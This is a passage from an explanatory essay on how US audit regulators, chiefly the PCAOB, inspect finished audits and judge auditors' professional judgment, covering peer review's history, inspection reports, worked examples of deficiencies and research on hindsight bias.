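# How inspection and enforcement hold auditors to account for their professional judgment

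## What is an auditor's professional judgment, and who checked it before 2002?

In a financial audit, accountants from outside a company examine its accounts and publish an opinion on whether those accounts give a fair picture. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to provide audited statements when they register new securities and again every year (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Until 2002, the profession mostly policed itself. That year, after a run of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards, inspects finished audits and disciplines the firms and people who break the rules.

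Much of what the inspectors review is professional judgment, meaning the decisions a trained auditor makes within the standards where no rule dictates the answer. It is harder to hold someone to account for a judgment than for breaking a rule. Alignment audits, which examine whether an AI system pursues the goals and follows the limits its developer intends, now raise the same problem because their conclusions also rest on judgment.

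### What an audit opinion promises

The auditor's opinion is a single sentence. In the model report in the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the standard on clean audit reports, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects, the financial position of the Company" and its results, in conformity with the company's accounting framework. Auditors call this an unqualified opinion. An auditor who cannot give one may issue a qualified opinion (fair, except for a stated problem), an adverse opinion (not fair) or a disclaimer (the auditor could not reach an opinion). The rest of the report describes the limits of the opinion. Management prepared the accounts and is responsible for them, and the auditor examined the evidence "on a test basis", meaning by checking a selection of items.

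An audit offers reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of serious error. *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's general standard on the auditor's duties, defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a serious error, to "an appropriately low level". The definition does not give a number for "high" or "low".

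"Serious" here means material. Under the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), an error is material when a reasonable person would very probably think it mattered. An auditor looks only for errors that could change what an investor thinks of the company.

The auditor needs "sufficient appropriate" evidence to support the opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, "sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence, and the auditor should gather more for riskier items. "Appropriate" refers to its quality. The evidence has to be relevant to the point in question and come from a trustworthy source. For example, a letter from a company's bank confirming a balance is generally better evidence than the company's own ledger. Gathering more of the same weak evidence does not make up for its weakness, and asking the company's staff is never enough by itself.

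### Where the rules run out

All of these definitions require someone to make a decision, as an example in the SEC staff's bulletin shows. A company's accounts include several errors that together overstate net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Many auditors used a rule of thumb that treated anything below 5% as immaterial. The staff considers whether the auditor may apply that rule without looking further.

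The SEC staff answered no. They accepted 5% as a first step but said the auditor must then consider the error's effects. A company that earned 50 cents a share and reported 52 has made an error of only 4%, but if analysts had forecast 51, the company appears to have beaten a forecast it missed. The error might also trigger a bonus for the managers who made it, or keep the company within the terms of a loan. However, nobody can estimate the cost of a pending lawsuit as closely as the sum owed to suppliers, so an error that would matter in the sum owed may be trivial in the lawsuit estimate.

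No formula settles such a case. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, considered numerical guides to materiality in 1980 and decided that no general standard could capture everything that goes into "an experienced human judgment". It had seen one study in which auditors differed widely on materiality. The PCAOB therefore defines professional judgment by the person and the process. The auditor must apply relevant training, knowledge and experience to reach "well-reasoned conclusions" about what to do in the circumstances.

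Besides materiality, auditors must judge which accounts carry the most risk, how much to test, and whether to believe management's estimates, such as what a doubtful loan is worth. For most larger public companies, the auditor must now describe in the published report any material matter that called for especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment, and the PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one.

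Anyone checking an auditor's judgment afterwards depends on the file of working papers, which records the procedures done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the team did and what it concluded. Harder judgments need fuller notes. The file must also include evidence that contradicts the final conclusion and disagreements within the team. Auditors must keep the file for seven years, and once they have closed it they may add dated notes but remove nothing. If the file does not show that the team did a piece of work, the auditor's word that it did is not enough.

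### Why investors cannot check for themselves

Investors see the auditor's opinion but never the working papers, and a clean opinion reads much the same whether the audit team investigated doubtful invoices or took management's word for them. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes the auditor's assurance as essentially a credence good for outside investors, meaning a good whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. The passage of time reveals little more, because most accounts contain no large fraud and a careless audit therefore usually does no visible harm. An audit is supposed to narrow the gap between what a company knows about itself and what investors know, as a notice in the Federal Register (2017) explains. In doing so, it creates a second gap between what the auditor knows about the audit and what anyone else knows.

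The company being audited pays the auditor, but the people who rely on the audit are mostly shareholders and lenders. An auditor who insists on a correction the company doesn't want may lose the client. By the late 1990s, audit firms also risked losing consulting fees, because they were increasingly selling consulting services to the companies they audited.

Even when both act in good faith, a company and its auditor may well settle on a cheaper audit than investors would choose. Gipper and colleagues point out that auditors probably know of changes that would improve their audits, but the changes cost money and it is not obvious that companies want to pay for them. When investors lose faith in corporate accounts generally, the whole market suffers, and the company and auditor who skimped bear only part of the damage. This is the main economic case for having an outsider check the work, though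 it leaves open who the outsider should be.

### Firms that reviewed each other

For a quarter of a century before 2002, the outside check on an audit firm came from another audit firm. After a series of corporate failures and bribery scandals in the 1970s, Congress held hearings on the profession, and one subcommittee wanted government inspections. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, responded in 1977 by introducing peer review. At least once every three years, reviewers from the profession would examine a selection of a firm's audits and its system of quality control, meaning the firm's own policies and checks for meeting the standards. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) describes a voluntary scheme that many firms did not join. AICPA members voted down a proposal to make it compulsory, then accepted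 one in January 1988, after the SEC had threatened to start its own inspections.

A firm due for review could ask the AICPA or an association of firms to put a team together, or it could pick another firm as its reviewer, as more than 90% did. Several of the studies Löhlein collects support the complaint that firms could influence their own reviews. Anantharaman found in 2012 that firms which chose their reviewer got better results than firms reviewed by an AICPA team. Lennox and Pittman found in 2010 that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad report. In a survey that Russell and Armitage published in 2006, almost half of the reviewed firms admitted to working on the selected files before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewer would see.

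Other evidence is more favourable to peer review. Wallace found in 1991 that the type of reviewer was not linked to the result. Hilary and Lennox found in 2005 that reviewers were harsher on local competitors, which may mean that other reviewers were too lenient or, equally, that rivals were unfair. They also found that clients moved towards firms with clean reviews and away from firms with bad ones. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel reported in 2009 that firms with more weaknesses in their peer reviews also had more audit failures, as measured by lawsuits and malpractice claims, so the reviewers were evidently detecting real problems. Löhlein concludes that outside review, whether by peers or by government, tends to go with better audits. On this evidence, peer review was lenient and open to gaming but had some value.

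The profession's limited power to investigate and discipline auditors is harder to dispute. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes these limits, drawing on an expert panel's work from two years earlier. The profession's bodies could not subpoena records or witnesses. They could impose only sanctions their members had agreed to accept, and the most severe was to exclude a firm from the benefits of membership. They also had no legal power to keep an investigation confidential, which slowed their inquiries into alleged audit failures. The panel considered the quality control standards so general that firms with weak practices could still meet them.

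The Public Oversight Board oversaw peer review, and its five public members were there to represent the public interest. In its final annual report, the Public Oversight Board (2002) described itself as independent and funded by dues from the member audit firms. A new charter in 2001 capped its budget at $5.2 million a year. The board said the idea came from the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms. The cap was more than 50% above the board's regular spending, and the board told GAO that it had enough money to do its work. Even so, the firms under supervision had put a condition on the board's funding, and the expert panel had called for funding without conditions.

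### Enron, Andersen and the end of self-regulation

Enron, an energy company and one of the largest corporations in the United States, collapsed at the end of 2001. Accounting frauds there, at the telecommunications company WorldCom and at other large firms came to light within months of one another. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest audit firms in the world, had audited both Enron and WorldCom. Löhlein records that Deloitte & Touche had given Andersen a clean peer review in the year Enron collapsed.

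A peer review covered a sample of audits and the firm's general system, so a clean result did not guarantee that each audit was sound. The headlines left out this distinction. Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving today's "Big Four".

On January 17, 2002, the chairman of the SEC outlined a replacement for the old system. The agency had worked it out with the AICPA and the largest firms, apparently without consulting the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board resolved to dissolve itself, and by May 1 it was gone. GAO called self-regulation "broken" and asked for the government to create a new body. Shaun O'Malley, who had once run the audit firm Price Waterhouse and had chaired the expert panel, told senators that the existing arrangement was "extensive, Byzantine, and insufficient". His testimony appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor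 Protection Act of 2002* (2002), the report on the Senate bill that led to Sarbanes-Oxley. President Bush signed the Act on July 30, 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002) reports that some considered it the most far-reaching securities law since the 1930s.

The Act gave the new board four powers. First, it registers audit firms, and no firm may audit a US public company without registering. The Senate Banking Committee called this the linchpin of the board's authority, since a firm that loses its registration can no longer do those audits. More than 1,600 firms are registered, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Second, the board sets audit standards. In 2003 it adopted the profession's general standards as a stopgap, and it kept them for 21 years, until it adopted AS 1000 (PCAOB, 2024). Third, it inspects firms, every year if they have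 more than 100 public-company clients and at least every three years otherwise. Fourth, it investigates and disciplines firms and individuals. It can demand testimony and working papers, impose fines, bar people from auditing public companies and revoke a firm's registration.

Several features of the board's design address complaints about the old regime. The SEC appoints the five members and can review the board's rules and penalties. Only two of the five come from accountancy, and none may do other work while serving. Most of the funding now comes from publicly traded companies instead of audit firms' dues. Critics saw a drawback, since peer reviewers were practising auditors who knew the work. Löhlein notes that many scholars have described the change as a trade of expertise for independence.

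Other countries made similar changes, many in direct response to the American reform. Canada set up the Canadian Public Accountability Board, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) now does this work in the UK. The British had started before the American reform. The American expert panel looked at their model in 2000, when it was new and not yet fully running, and recommended leaving the AICPA's staff and committees where they were.

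## How does an inspector review an audit after it is finished?

Under the old peer reviews, most firms picked their own reviewer, and some also chose which audits the reviewer would see. In a PCAOB inspection, the firm can't choose its inspectors, the board's staff select the audits, and the firm must give them any record they request. Section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Inspections of registered public accounting firms*, outlines the inspection process, and the board's rules specify the steps.

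*Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a May 2026 speech by a PCAOB board member, reports that in 2025 the board inspected more than 200 firms, 70 of them outside the United States, and reviewed portions of more than 880 audits.

### Choosing the firms and the audits

Under *Section 4. Inspections* of its rules, the PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Each year it also inspects at least 5% of the firms that sign no opinions but do a substantial share of the work on another firm's audit. It can order a special inspection of a particular problem at any time, on its own initiative or at the SEC's request.

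The inspection of PwC, one of the Big Four, shows how inspectors select audits. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), one of six reports on the largest firms that the PCAOB (2026) posted on August 13, covers 64 PwC audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. Inspectors chose 48 because something about the company or the audit looked risky, and 12 at random. A "target team" that studies a few current topics, such as the audit work that firms send to service centers abroad, reviewed the other four. PwC separately reported that 71 clients made up about 4% of its public-company audits. That implies a total of nearly 1,800, so the inspectors reviewed about one in 28.

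Inspectors read only parts of each audit. They favor areas that are complex, that are more likely to contain a serious error, or where auditors have repeatedly fallen short. At PwC, they looked at revenue in 49 of the 64 audits they reviewed and at inventory in only 12. They may also pick some areas just so that the firm cannot predict the selection.

Choosing audits by risk finds more problems, but the results then reflect the risky audits better than the firm as a whole. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) shows that inspectors also picked 48 of 64 audits for risk the year before, and that those 48 included 17 of the 18 audits with the most serious findings. The random picks give the partner on a low-risk audit some reason to expect an inspection.

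### From the working papers to a draft report

The inspectors begin with the file. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, they read the working papers for each area they have chosen and interview the people who did the audit. The fieldwork takes from a few days to a few weeks for each audit, according to *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a 2020 speech by J. Robert Brown, then a PCAOB board member. Inspectors may also read the company's public filings, press releases and news coverage, and follow its calls with investors.

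Inspectors rely only on the records the auditor kept and what the company made public, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can usually tell whether the auditor had enough evidence, but often not whether the accounts were right.

An inspector who suspects a gap in the audit first discusses it with the firm, which may provide more documents. If the doubt remains, the inspector describes it on a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in the inspection report. Meanwhile, the firm may do the missing work, tell the company that its accounts need correcting, or take steps to stop investors from relying on the original opinion. These steps do not necessarily remove the finding, because inspectors judge the evidence the firm had on the day it signed the opinion.

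The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to respond. The board can adopt the draft, revise it or send the staff back for more work. Section 104(f) of the Act requires the board to attach the firm's response to the final report, leaving out anything confidential. If the firm asks, the board routinely keeps confidential any passage of the response about a point that the board dropped or corrected. Readers therefore cannot see which findings a firm persuaded the board to drop. The board redacted at least part of PwC's response.

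### Taking a finding to the SEC

A firm that still disagrees with the final report can ask the SEC to review it under Section 104(h), following the procedure in Rule 140, part of the SEC's *Subpart A — Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (Regulation P)*. The firm must normally have disputed the finding at the draft stage, and it must ask within 30 days of receiving the final report. Once it asks, the board cannot publish the disputed passage unless the SEC decides otherwise. The SEC takes up to 30 days to decide whether to hear the case and, if it does, normally up to 75 more to decide it.

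The SEC considers whether the finding is "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise at odds with the purposes of the Act. This test is lenient because the board needs a reasoned basis for its finding but doesn't have to show that the SEC would have reached the same one. If the board fails the test, the SEC can order the board to rewrite the passage or keep it out of the public report permanently. The SEC's decision is normally secret, and the Act closes the usual routes for appealing it in court.

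Outsiders can only infer the results of these challenges from redactions in the published reports. *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), by King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors, describes a rise in challenges to published findings in recent years. Several reports from 2024 and 2025 appeared with passages redacted "pending resolution" of an SEC review. The PCAOB later reissued one of them without the word "pending" but with the redaction still in place, which suggests that the audit firm won. King & Spalding considers 2026 an unusually good time to challenge findings because the leaders of the PCAOB and the SEC want less aggressive inspections. However, the law firm sells this service, and the evidence that challenges succeed is limited to the change in wording on one redacted report.

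### What the published report contains

The report has four main parts, and only three of them are public from the start.

| Part | What goes into it | Example from PwC's 2025 inspection | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed | Six of 64 audits | Yes |
| I.B | Other breaches of the board's standards and rules | In four of 61 audits, PwC filed inaccurate details about other accounting firms that took part | Yes |
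| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence from clients | 132 possible breaches that PwC found itself, including 74 investments in audit clients | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's system of quality control | Unknown | Only if the firm does not fix them within 12 months |

In most of the PwC audits, the firm gave one opinion on the accounts and another on the company's internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. A Part I.A deficiency can concern either opinion. In Part I.A, the board lists any audits with a wrong opinion first, then those with several deficiencies, then those with one. PwC had no audits in the first group.

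A Part I.A deficiency therefore does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an industry body, counts one restatement (a correction of accounts already published) among 312 audits that the board reviewed in 2025. But the figure does not prove that the other accounts were sound, because the inspectors had no direct access to the companies' books.

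The reports do not name the companies. PwC's six appear as Issuer A to Issuer F, each with its industry. The Act leaves most of the reports' form and content to the board, and its first members chose to omit the names. Brown wanted later members to reconsider. Without names, investors cannot connect a finding to a company they own, and even the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, may never hear of it. He also thought that auditors would work harder to avoid findings that named a client. Naming a company could harm it for its auditor's failings, but he considered the likely harm negligible. The board did accept one change in 2020, when it added Part I.B, which makes public a kind of breach that had mostly been disclosed only to the firms.

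### One finding in detail

PwC's Issuer C is in the "consumer discretionary" sector, which covers non-essential goods and services such as clothing and hotels. It owned long-lived assets and held leases. A company may have to write down such assets if they will no longer earn back their value in the accounts. Issuer C tested this by forecasting the cash that each group of assets would bring in. It started from each group's profit and loss report, adjusted it for certain expenses and assumed a rate of revenue growth.

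The growth rate can decide whether a company has to write down an asset. Suppose the accounts value a group of shops at $100 million, and the shops should bring in $9 million in cash next year. If that amount stays flat for ten years, the total is $90 million and the company faces a write-down. If it grows by 4% a year, the total is about $108 million and the shops stay at $100 million in the accounts.

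The inspectors' finding consisted of four deficiencies. PwC had not itself tested whether the expense adjustments were appropriate. For one group of assets, it had not evaluated whether the company had a reasonable basis for its growth rate, including whether the company could carry out the plans behind it. PwC had also chosen to test the company's internal reviews of the forecasts, but it had not examined what the reviewers did to check the adjustments or what they did to check the growth rate.

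The inspectors found that PwC had not done enough to know whether the growth rate was reasonable. They did not claim that it was too high.

Other findings in the August reports are similar. An EY client had recorded no tax liability on certain foreign profits because it planned to keep the money invested abroad. EY asked management about those plans but did nothing else to check them. At PwC's Issuer D, the auditors tested revenue from amended contracts by looking at customers' payments, but every payment they tested had arrived before the amendment took effect. They had not established that this evidence was relevant. In each case the auditor had skipped a step. It is much harder for an inspector to fault a team that did the work and reached a debatable conclusion.

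### Why criticisms of the firm's system can stay secret

For Part II, the inspectors look at how the firm is run. They may interview its leaders and read partners' personnel files to learn whether pay and promotion reward good audits or success in selling services. They may study how the firm decides whether to accept a risky client. Sometimes they compare their own review of an audit with the firm's internal review of it. They also look for patterns in the deficiencies they find, since the same mistake on several unrelated audits may point to poor training or guidance.

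Section 104(g)(2) forbids the board to publish these criticisms if the firm fixes the problem, to the board's satisfaction, within 12 months of the report. The firm submits its evidence, the head of inspections makes a recommendation and the board decides. If the board is not satisfied, it publishes the criticism, though the firm may first ask the SEC to review that decision too. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) added such criticisms to two earlier reports.

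The delay gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems. If the board published the criticism at once, the firm's reputation would already be damaged, and the firm would gain less by fixing the problem quickly. But the delay also keeps investors uninformed for a long time. The PwC report is dated June 12, 2026, and covers audits of accounts mostly for 2024. Readers cannot tell whether its Part II contains any criticisms, because these can stay secret until June 2027, and permanently if PwC fixes them.

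The early board left out nearly all discussion of firms' systems, which went further than the law required. It feared that describing the systems without the criticisms would give a "distorted and misleading impression".

### How British and Canadian inspectors differ

The PCAOB either includes an inspected audit in Part I.A of its report or leaves it out, without grading it. In the UK, the FRC's inspectors have for years graded each audit they review as good, limited improvements required, improvements required, or significant improvements required. A firm's headline figure is usually the share of its reviewed audits in the top two grades. The FRC also sends its findings on each audit to the company's audit committee, while audit committees in the United States depend on the auditor to pass on the PCAOB's findings.

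Grades show readers whether an audit failed narrowly or badly, and they recognize good work. But grading also requires more judgment from the inspector, who has to decide whether an improvement is "limited", and that decision can change a firm's headline figure.

The Canadian Public Accountability Board puts more emphasis on correcting problems. It treats a finding as significant when the auditor has to do more work to support the opinion or make major changes to the way it audits. In the late 2010s it also began to give more weight to the largest firms' quality systems, alongside its reviews of their audit files.

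The PCAOB can rely on a foreign regulator's inspection to some degree if the foreign firm asks it to. It first considers whether that regulator is independent of the profession, including whether auditors have any influence over its funding.

### The 2026 plan to inspect systems first

The American board now plans a similar shift. In June 2026 its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that the inspection program had changed little since the board's creation. Inspectors draw conclusions about a whole firm from a non-statistical sample of its audits and do only limited direct testing of its system of quality control. He wants them to mainly examine that system and use the audit files to confirm that it works in practice.

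He offered three cases in support. At Arthur Andersen, according to its critics, power was spread so widely among partners and local offices that the firm could not make sure the right accounting answer prevailed, even when someone knew it. At Marcum, regulators alleged that audits of SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a business, had grown faster than the firm could handle. The third case was Adelphia, another scandal of the early 2000s. The audit firm's system flagged the client as risky and the firm assigned a special review partner, but the SEC alleged that this did little to control the outcome.

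The Adelphia case is also a good argument for reading files. The firm had a sensible procedure and followed it as far as appointing the partner. An inspector would have had to open the audit to discover that the extra review had little effect. Logothetis accepts this point, and says that the board will keep a baseline of ordinary file reviews and may look at more files. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he said in April that inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients and areas. This could direct inspectors to the right audits if the firm has recognized its weak spots and described them candidly.

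The new approach depends on a new standard, QC 1000, which requires each firm to identify the particular risks to the quality of its audits and design policies against them. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Asks for Stakeholder Feedback on Strategic Priorities* reports that the version the board adopted in May 2024 would also require every firm to send the board a yearly evaluation of its quality control system. Firms that audit more than 100 public companies would also have to appoint at least one outsider to independently judge the system.

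Some firms complained that parts of the standard cost more than expected and might do little for audit quality. The board postponed the start date by a year. In June 2026 it proposed what Logothetis called "narrow revisions", and it adopted amendments on September 9. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved them on November 2. The standard takes effect on December 15, 2026.

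The board has not yet settled how the new inspections will work. It has created an Inspections Modernization Council of outside experts to help design them. The draft strategic plan it released for comment in July included objectives to focus inspections on quality control systems and to make inspection reports clearer (Ho, *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*, 2026). The board approved the final plan for 2026 to 2030 on November 19 (PCAOB, *All Updates and News Releases*, 2026).

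In the May speech that gave the figures for 2025, one board member supported more attention to quality control but was hesitant to abandon the current way of choosing and reviewing audits. The member said the board should first consider whether those file reviews have been "the biggest driver of improvements to audit quality".

Another objection is that the public will see less. Under section 104(g)(2), a criticism of an audit can go into the public part of the report, but a criticism of the system has to stay secret for a year and perhaps forever. If inspectors spend more time on systems, more of their findings may go into Part II. Logothetis replied that the board was "not looking to move findings into less visible parts of inspection reports". He expects the new model to let the board explain findings on individual audits more clearly, and he believes the board can tell the public useful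 things about audit quality without revealing what the law protects.

This is a statement of intent, and the law has not changed. The Act protects only criticisms and potential defects from disclosure, and Brown pointed out in 2020 that the board could discuss other aspects of a firm's system in public, as it did in its first reports on the Big Four in 2004. But the early board thought that describing a system without the criticisms would mislead readers. Findings about particular audits are still the only criticisms the board can publish without first giving the firm a year to fix the problem, so the public has a direct interest in how many audit files inspectors continue to review.

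## When is an auditor's judgment wrong, and when is it only different?

Inspectors often find decisions in an audit file that they would have made differently, but that alone is no reason to criticize the auditor. They can fault a judgment on three grounds. The conclusion may have been false, meaning that the auditor approved accounts containing a serious error. The judgment may have been unreasonable given the evidence then available, even if the conclusion was right. Or the record may not show the auditor's reasoning, so a later reader cannot tell whether it was sound.

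Under the PCAOB's standards, an inspector can fault an auditor for poor reasoning or for a missing record. A false conclusion is a reason to look harder at the audit, but it does not by itself prove that the auditor did anything wrong.

### One growth rate and three auditors

An invented example shows how the grounds for finding a judgment wrong can apply separately. A company has bought a rival, and its accounts include $500 million of goodwill, the amount it paid above the value of the rival's identifiable assets, such as buildings and patents. The company must write the goodwill down if it is no longer worth that much, which depends on future sales. If sales grow by 6% a year, the goodwill is worth $520 million and no write-down is needed. If they grow by 4%, it is worth $470 million and the company must report a $30 million loss. Management forecasts 6% growth, though sales grew by 3%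 a year in the past.

If the value changes evenly with the growth rate, each percentage point of growth adds $25 million, and the goodwill is worth $500 million at growth of 5.2%. The auditor therefore has to judge whether there is good reason to expect at least 5.2% from a business that has been growing by 3%. If growth stayed at 3%, the goodwill would be worth $445 million and the loss would be $55 million.

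Three auditors each accepted management's forecast of 6% growth for a business that had been growing at 3%. One of them, Adams, asked what had changed, and management pointed to new supply contracts. Adams read the signed contracts, confirmed them with the customers and compared the promised volumes with the forecast. If the business sold $1 billion last year, 3% growth would add $30 million and 6% would add $60 million, so the contracts had to add about $30 million in first-year sales beyond what 3% growth would bring. Adams recorded this work, the past growth rate and the reasons for expecting faster growth.

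Baker's file has the 6% figure and the words "appears reasonable". Baker may have read the same contracts, or may have read nothing.

Chen wrote a 40-page memo on the valuation model, the outlook for the industry and several interviews with management. The memo never mentions that sales had been growing by 3%.

Eighteen months later, the largest new customer goes bankrupt, sales growth drops to 2% and the company writes off much of the goodwill. All three auditors accepted the same number, so they now look equally bad. An inspector should still clear Adams and fault Baker and Chen. If sales had grown by 7% instead, the inspector should have reached the same three verdicts.

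### What the standards let an inspector fault

The PCAOB's older standards explicitly protected auditors like Adams. They stated that "the auditor is not an insurer" and that the later discovery of a serious error did not "in and of itself" show poor judgment or a lack of care. They also drew on *Cooley on Torts*, a legal treatise that describes professionals as liable for carelessness and dishonesty but not for "pure errors of judgment".

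AS 1000, the general standard that replaced them, has neither passage. Audit firms asked the PCAOB to keep this kind of language, and the Center for Audit Quality (2023) warned that the new wording on care, assurance and judgment could cause misunderstanding. When the PCAOB adopted the standard, it replied that the meaning had not changed. It still accepted that auditors cannot attain absolute assurance, because they test only a selection of items, estimates are uncertain and dishonest managers can forge documents. An auditor accused of a bad judgment can cite that explanation, but the old text would have made the defense easier.

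An auditor's judgment about a forecast isn't false just because the forecast turned out wrong. Actual growth of 2% does not show that 6% was a poor forecast when Adams signed. The PCAOB expects auditors to evaluate estimates using information "that could reasonably be expected to be available" up to the date of their report, so the customer's later bankruptcy does not count against Adams. But if the customer had publicly warned of trouble a week before Adams signed, an inspector could hold that against Adams even if Adams never saw the warning.

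The second ground, unreasonable reasoning, comes from the requirement that an auditor's conclusions be "well-reasoned", which the board explains as thinking logically and analyzing the relevant information. The board's draft of AS 1000 went further and described professional judgment as making decisions such that the audit complied with all professional and legal requirements. Several firms objected that any breach would then prove bad judgment. They called this strict liability (liability without fault) and feared it would invite challenges to their judgments in hindsight. The board said it had not intended this and deleted the phrase. It accepted that "conclusions could vary" between auditors, but said that judgment does not allow "an arbitrary exercise of discretion". An auditor also cannot skip a mandatory step and defend the omission as a judgment.

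Chen's audit fails on this ground because Chen collected 40 pages of evidence supporting management and left out the strongest evidence against it. The PCAOB requires auditors to weigh evidence that contradicts management as well as evidence that supports it, and to consider their own possible bias. That bias can come from ordinary pressures, such as wanting to avoid a fight with management or meet a filing deadline. In a notice on the PCAOB's standard for auditing estimates, the SEC described how auditors may "anchor" on management's figure, taking it as their starting point and giving too much weight to whatever confirms it.

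Adams had to be skeptical but did not need conclusive proof. Under the draft of AS 1000, auditors were not to rely on evidence that was "less than persuasive". A commenter pointed out that this could stop auditors from using partial evidence even alongside better evidence, and the board restored the older wording, that the auditor must not be "satisfied with" such evidence. Adams may therefore use contracts that account for only part of the forecast, if other evidence supports the rest.

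Baker's audit fails on the third ground. The PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, requires the auditor to record the basis for the conclusion on any significant issue, and "appears reasonable" gives no basis. An experienced outsider must be able to follow the file but does not have to agree with the conclusion.

AS 1215 distinguishes work that an auditor failed to record from work that the auditor failed to do. If Baker can produce other persuasive evidence of having tested the forecast, such as dated emails or marked-up copies of the contracts, Baker only has to fill the gap in the file. A spoken explanation can only clarify written evidence, so if Baker has nothing else, Baker must follow the board's procedures for an audit found deficient after the opinion is public. The board has also cut the deadline for putting the file in order from 45 days after the report's release to 14.

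This ground is harsh on Baker, who may have reasoned as well as Adams. But inspectors arrive months later, when an auditor who knows what they are looking for can easily come up with good reasons that played no part in the decision. A drawback of the rule is that it gives auditors a motive to write more than the work needs.

Either failure can lead to a Part I.A deficiency, so inspectors could fault PwC's work on Issuer C's growth rate without claiming that the rate was too high.

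### How much evidence is enough

The contracts Adams relied on run for three years, but the forecast covers ten. Adams expected the customers to renew because they had renewed before. A fourth auditor, Diaz, decides from the same evidence that three years of contracts cannot support ten years of growth, and insists on 4% and a $30 million write-down. Both auditors have dealt with the evidence for and against, and either conclusion could be well-reasoned.

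An inspector who thinks like Diaz cannot fault Adams merely for preferring 6%. But the inspector can write that Adams lacked sufficient evidence for growth after the third year. That would be a proper finding under the standards, yet it may reflect the same difference of opinion, because how much evidence is sufficient is also a matter of judgment.

Glover, Taylor and Wu (2019), in *Mind the Gap*, examined this problem in audits of fair values and other complex estimates. A fair value is the price an asset would sell for, which the company has to estimate from a model if nobody trades the asset. Inspectors had kept finding deficiencies in this area even as they saw auditors improve. Using data from experienced auditors, the researchers found that auditors and inspectors interpreted the standards and weighed the evidence differently. The two groups also disagreed in several areas about what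 should count as a deficiency. The researchers concluded that poor auditing might be only part of the reason for the repeated findings.

The conference paper *The Gap between Auditing Experts' Performance and Regulatory Expectations when Auditing Fair Value Measurements* reports audit partners' views of inspections. The paper raises serious doubts about whether auditors can be as precise as the PCAOB expects when an estimate is extremely uncertain. The partners wanted inspectors to focus on the riskier parts of each audit, and said they would welcome specific guidance on evidence, procedures and documentation.

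The doubts about precision are reasonable. If the company in the example earns $200 million a year, an error of about $10 million is material under the 5% rule of thumb. A change of only 0.4 percentage points in the growth rate would change the value of the goodwill by that much, and no audit procedure can estimate ten years of growth that precisely. The auditor can check whether management's reasons are sound and whether the forecast fits the known facts, but a regulator cannot reasonably expect more.

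But both papers rely on auditors' accounts, and auditors have an interest in describing their deficiencies as differences of opinion. The papers are good evidence that the two sides disagree, but weak evidence about who is right. Many published findings are also very unlike the dispute between Adams and Diaz. For example, EY checked a client's plans for foreign profits only by asking its managers, so there was hardly any evidence to disagree about.

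A better test would be to give the same files to several inspectors and several auditors from other firms, and have each decide independently whether the evidence was sufficient. If inspectors disagreed with one another as often as they disagreed with auditors, a finding would depend heavily on which inspector read the file. If inspectors mostly agreed with one another but the auditors disagreed with them, the PCAOB would have a consistent standard that it had failed to explain.

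### Judging an audit after things have gone wrong

Someone who knows that the goodwill collapsed will find it hard to judge Adams's 6% as if they didn't know. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. A related problem is outcome bias, which means giving a bad result too much weight when judging the earlier decision. Many experiments have found that people are more likely to consider an auditor negligent, meaning careless by the standards of the profession, when they know that the audit ended badly.

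It can be fair to judge an audit more harshly after a bad result. Careless audits go wrong more often than careful ones, so a bad result is some evidence of carelessness. Imagine 1,000 audits, of which 50 were careless. Serious errors later come to light in 10 of the 50 careless audits and in 38 of the 950 careful ones. Someone who knows only that a serious error came to light should put the chance of carelessness at 10 in 48, or about 21%, compared with 5% beforehand. An estimate of 50% would be outcome bias, and an estimate of 10% would give the bad result too little weight.

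Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, tested people against this kind of benchmark. They used Bayes' rule, the formula behind the 21%, to calculate how much a bad outcome should change each person's own beliefs about an auditor, then compared the result with the person's actual judgment. Based on prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk, they expected people to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

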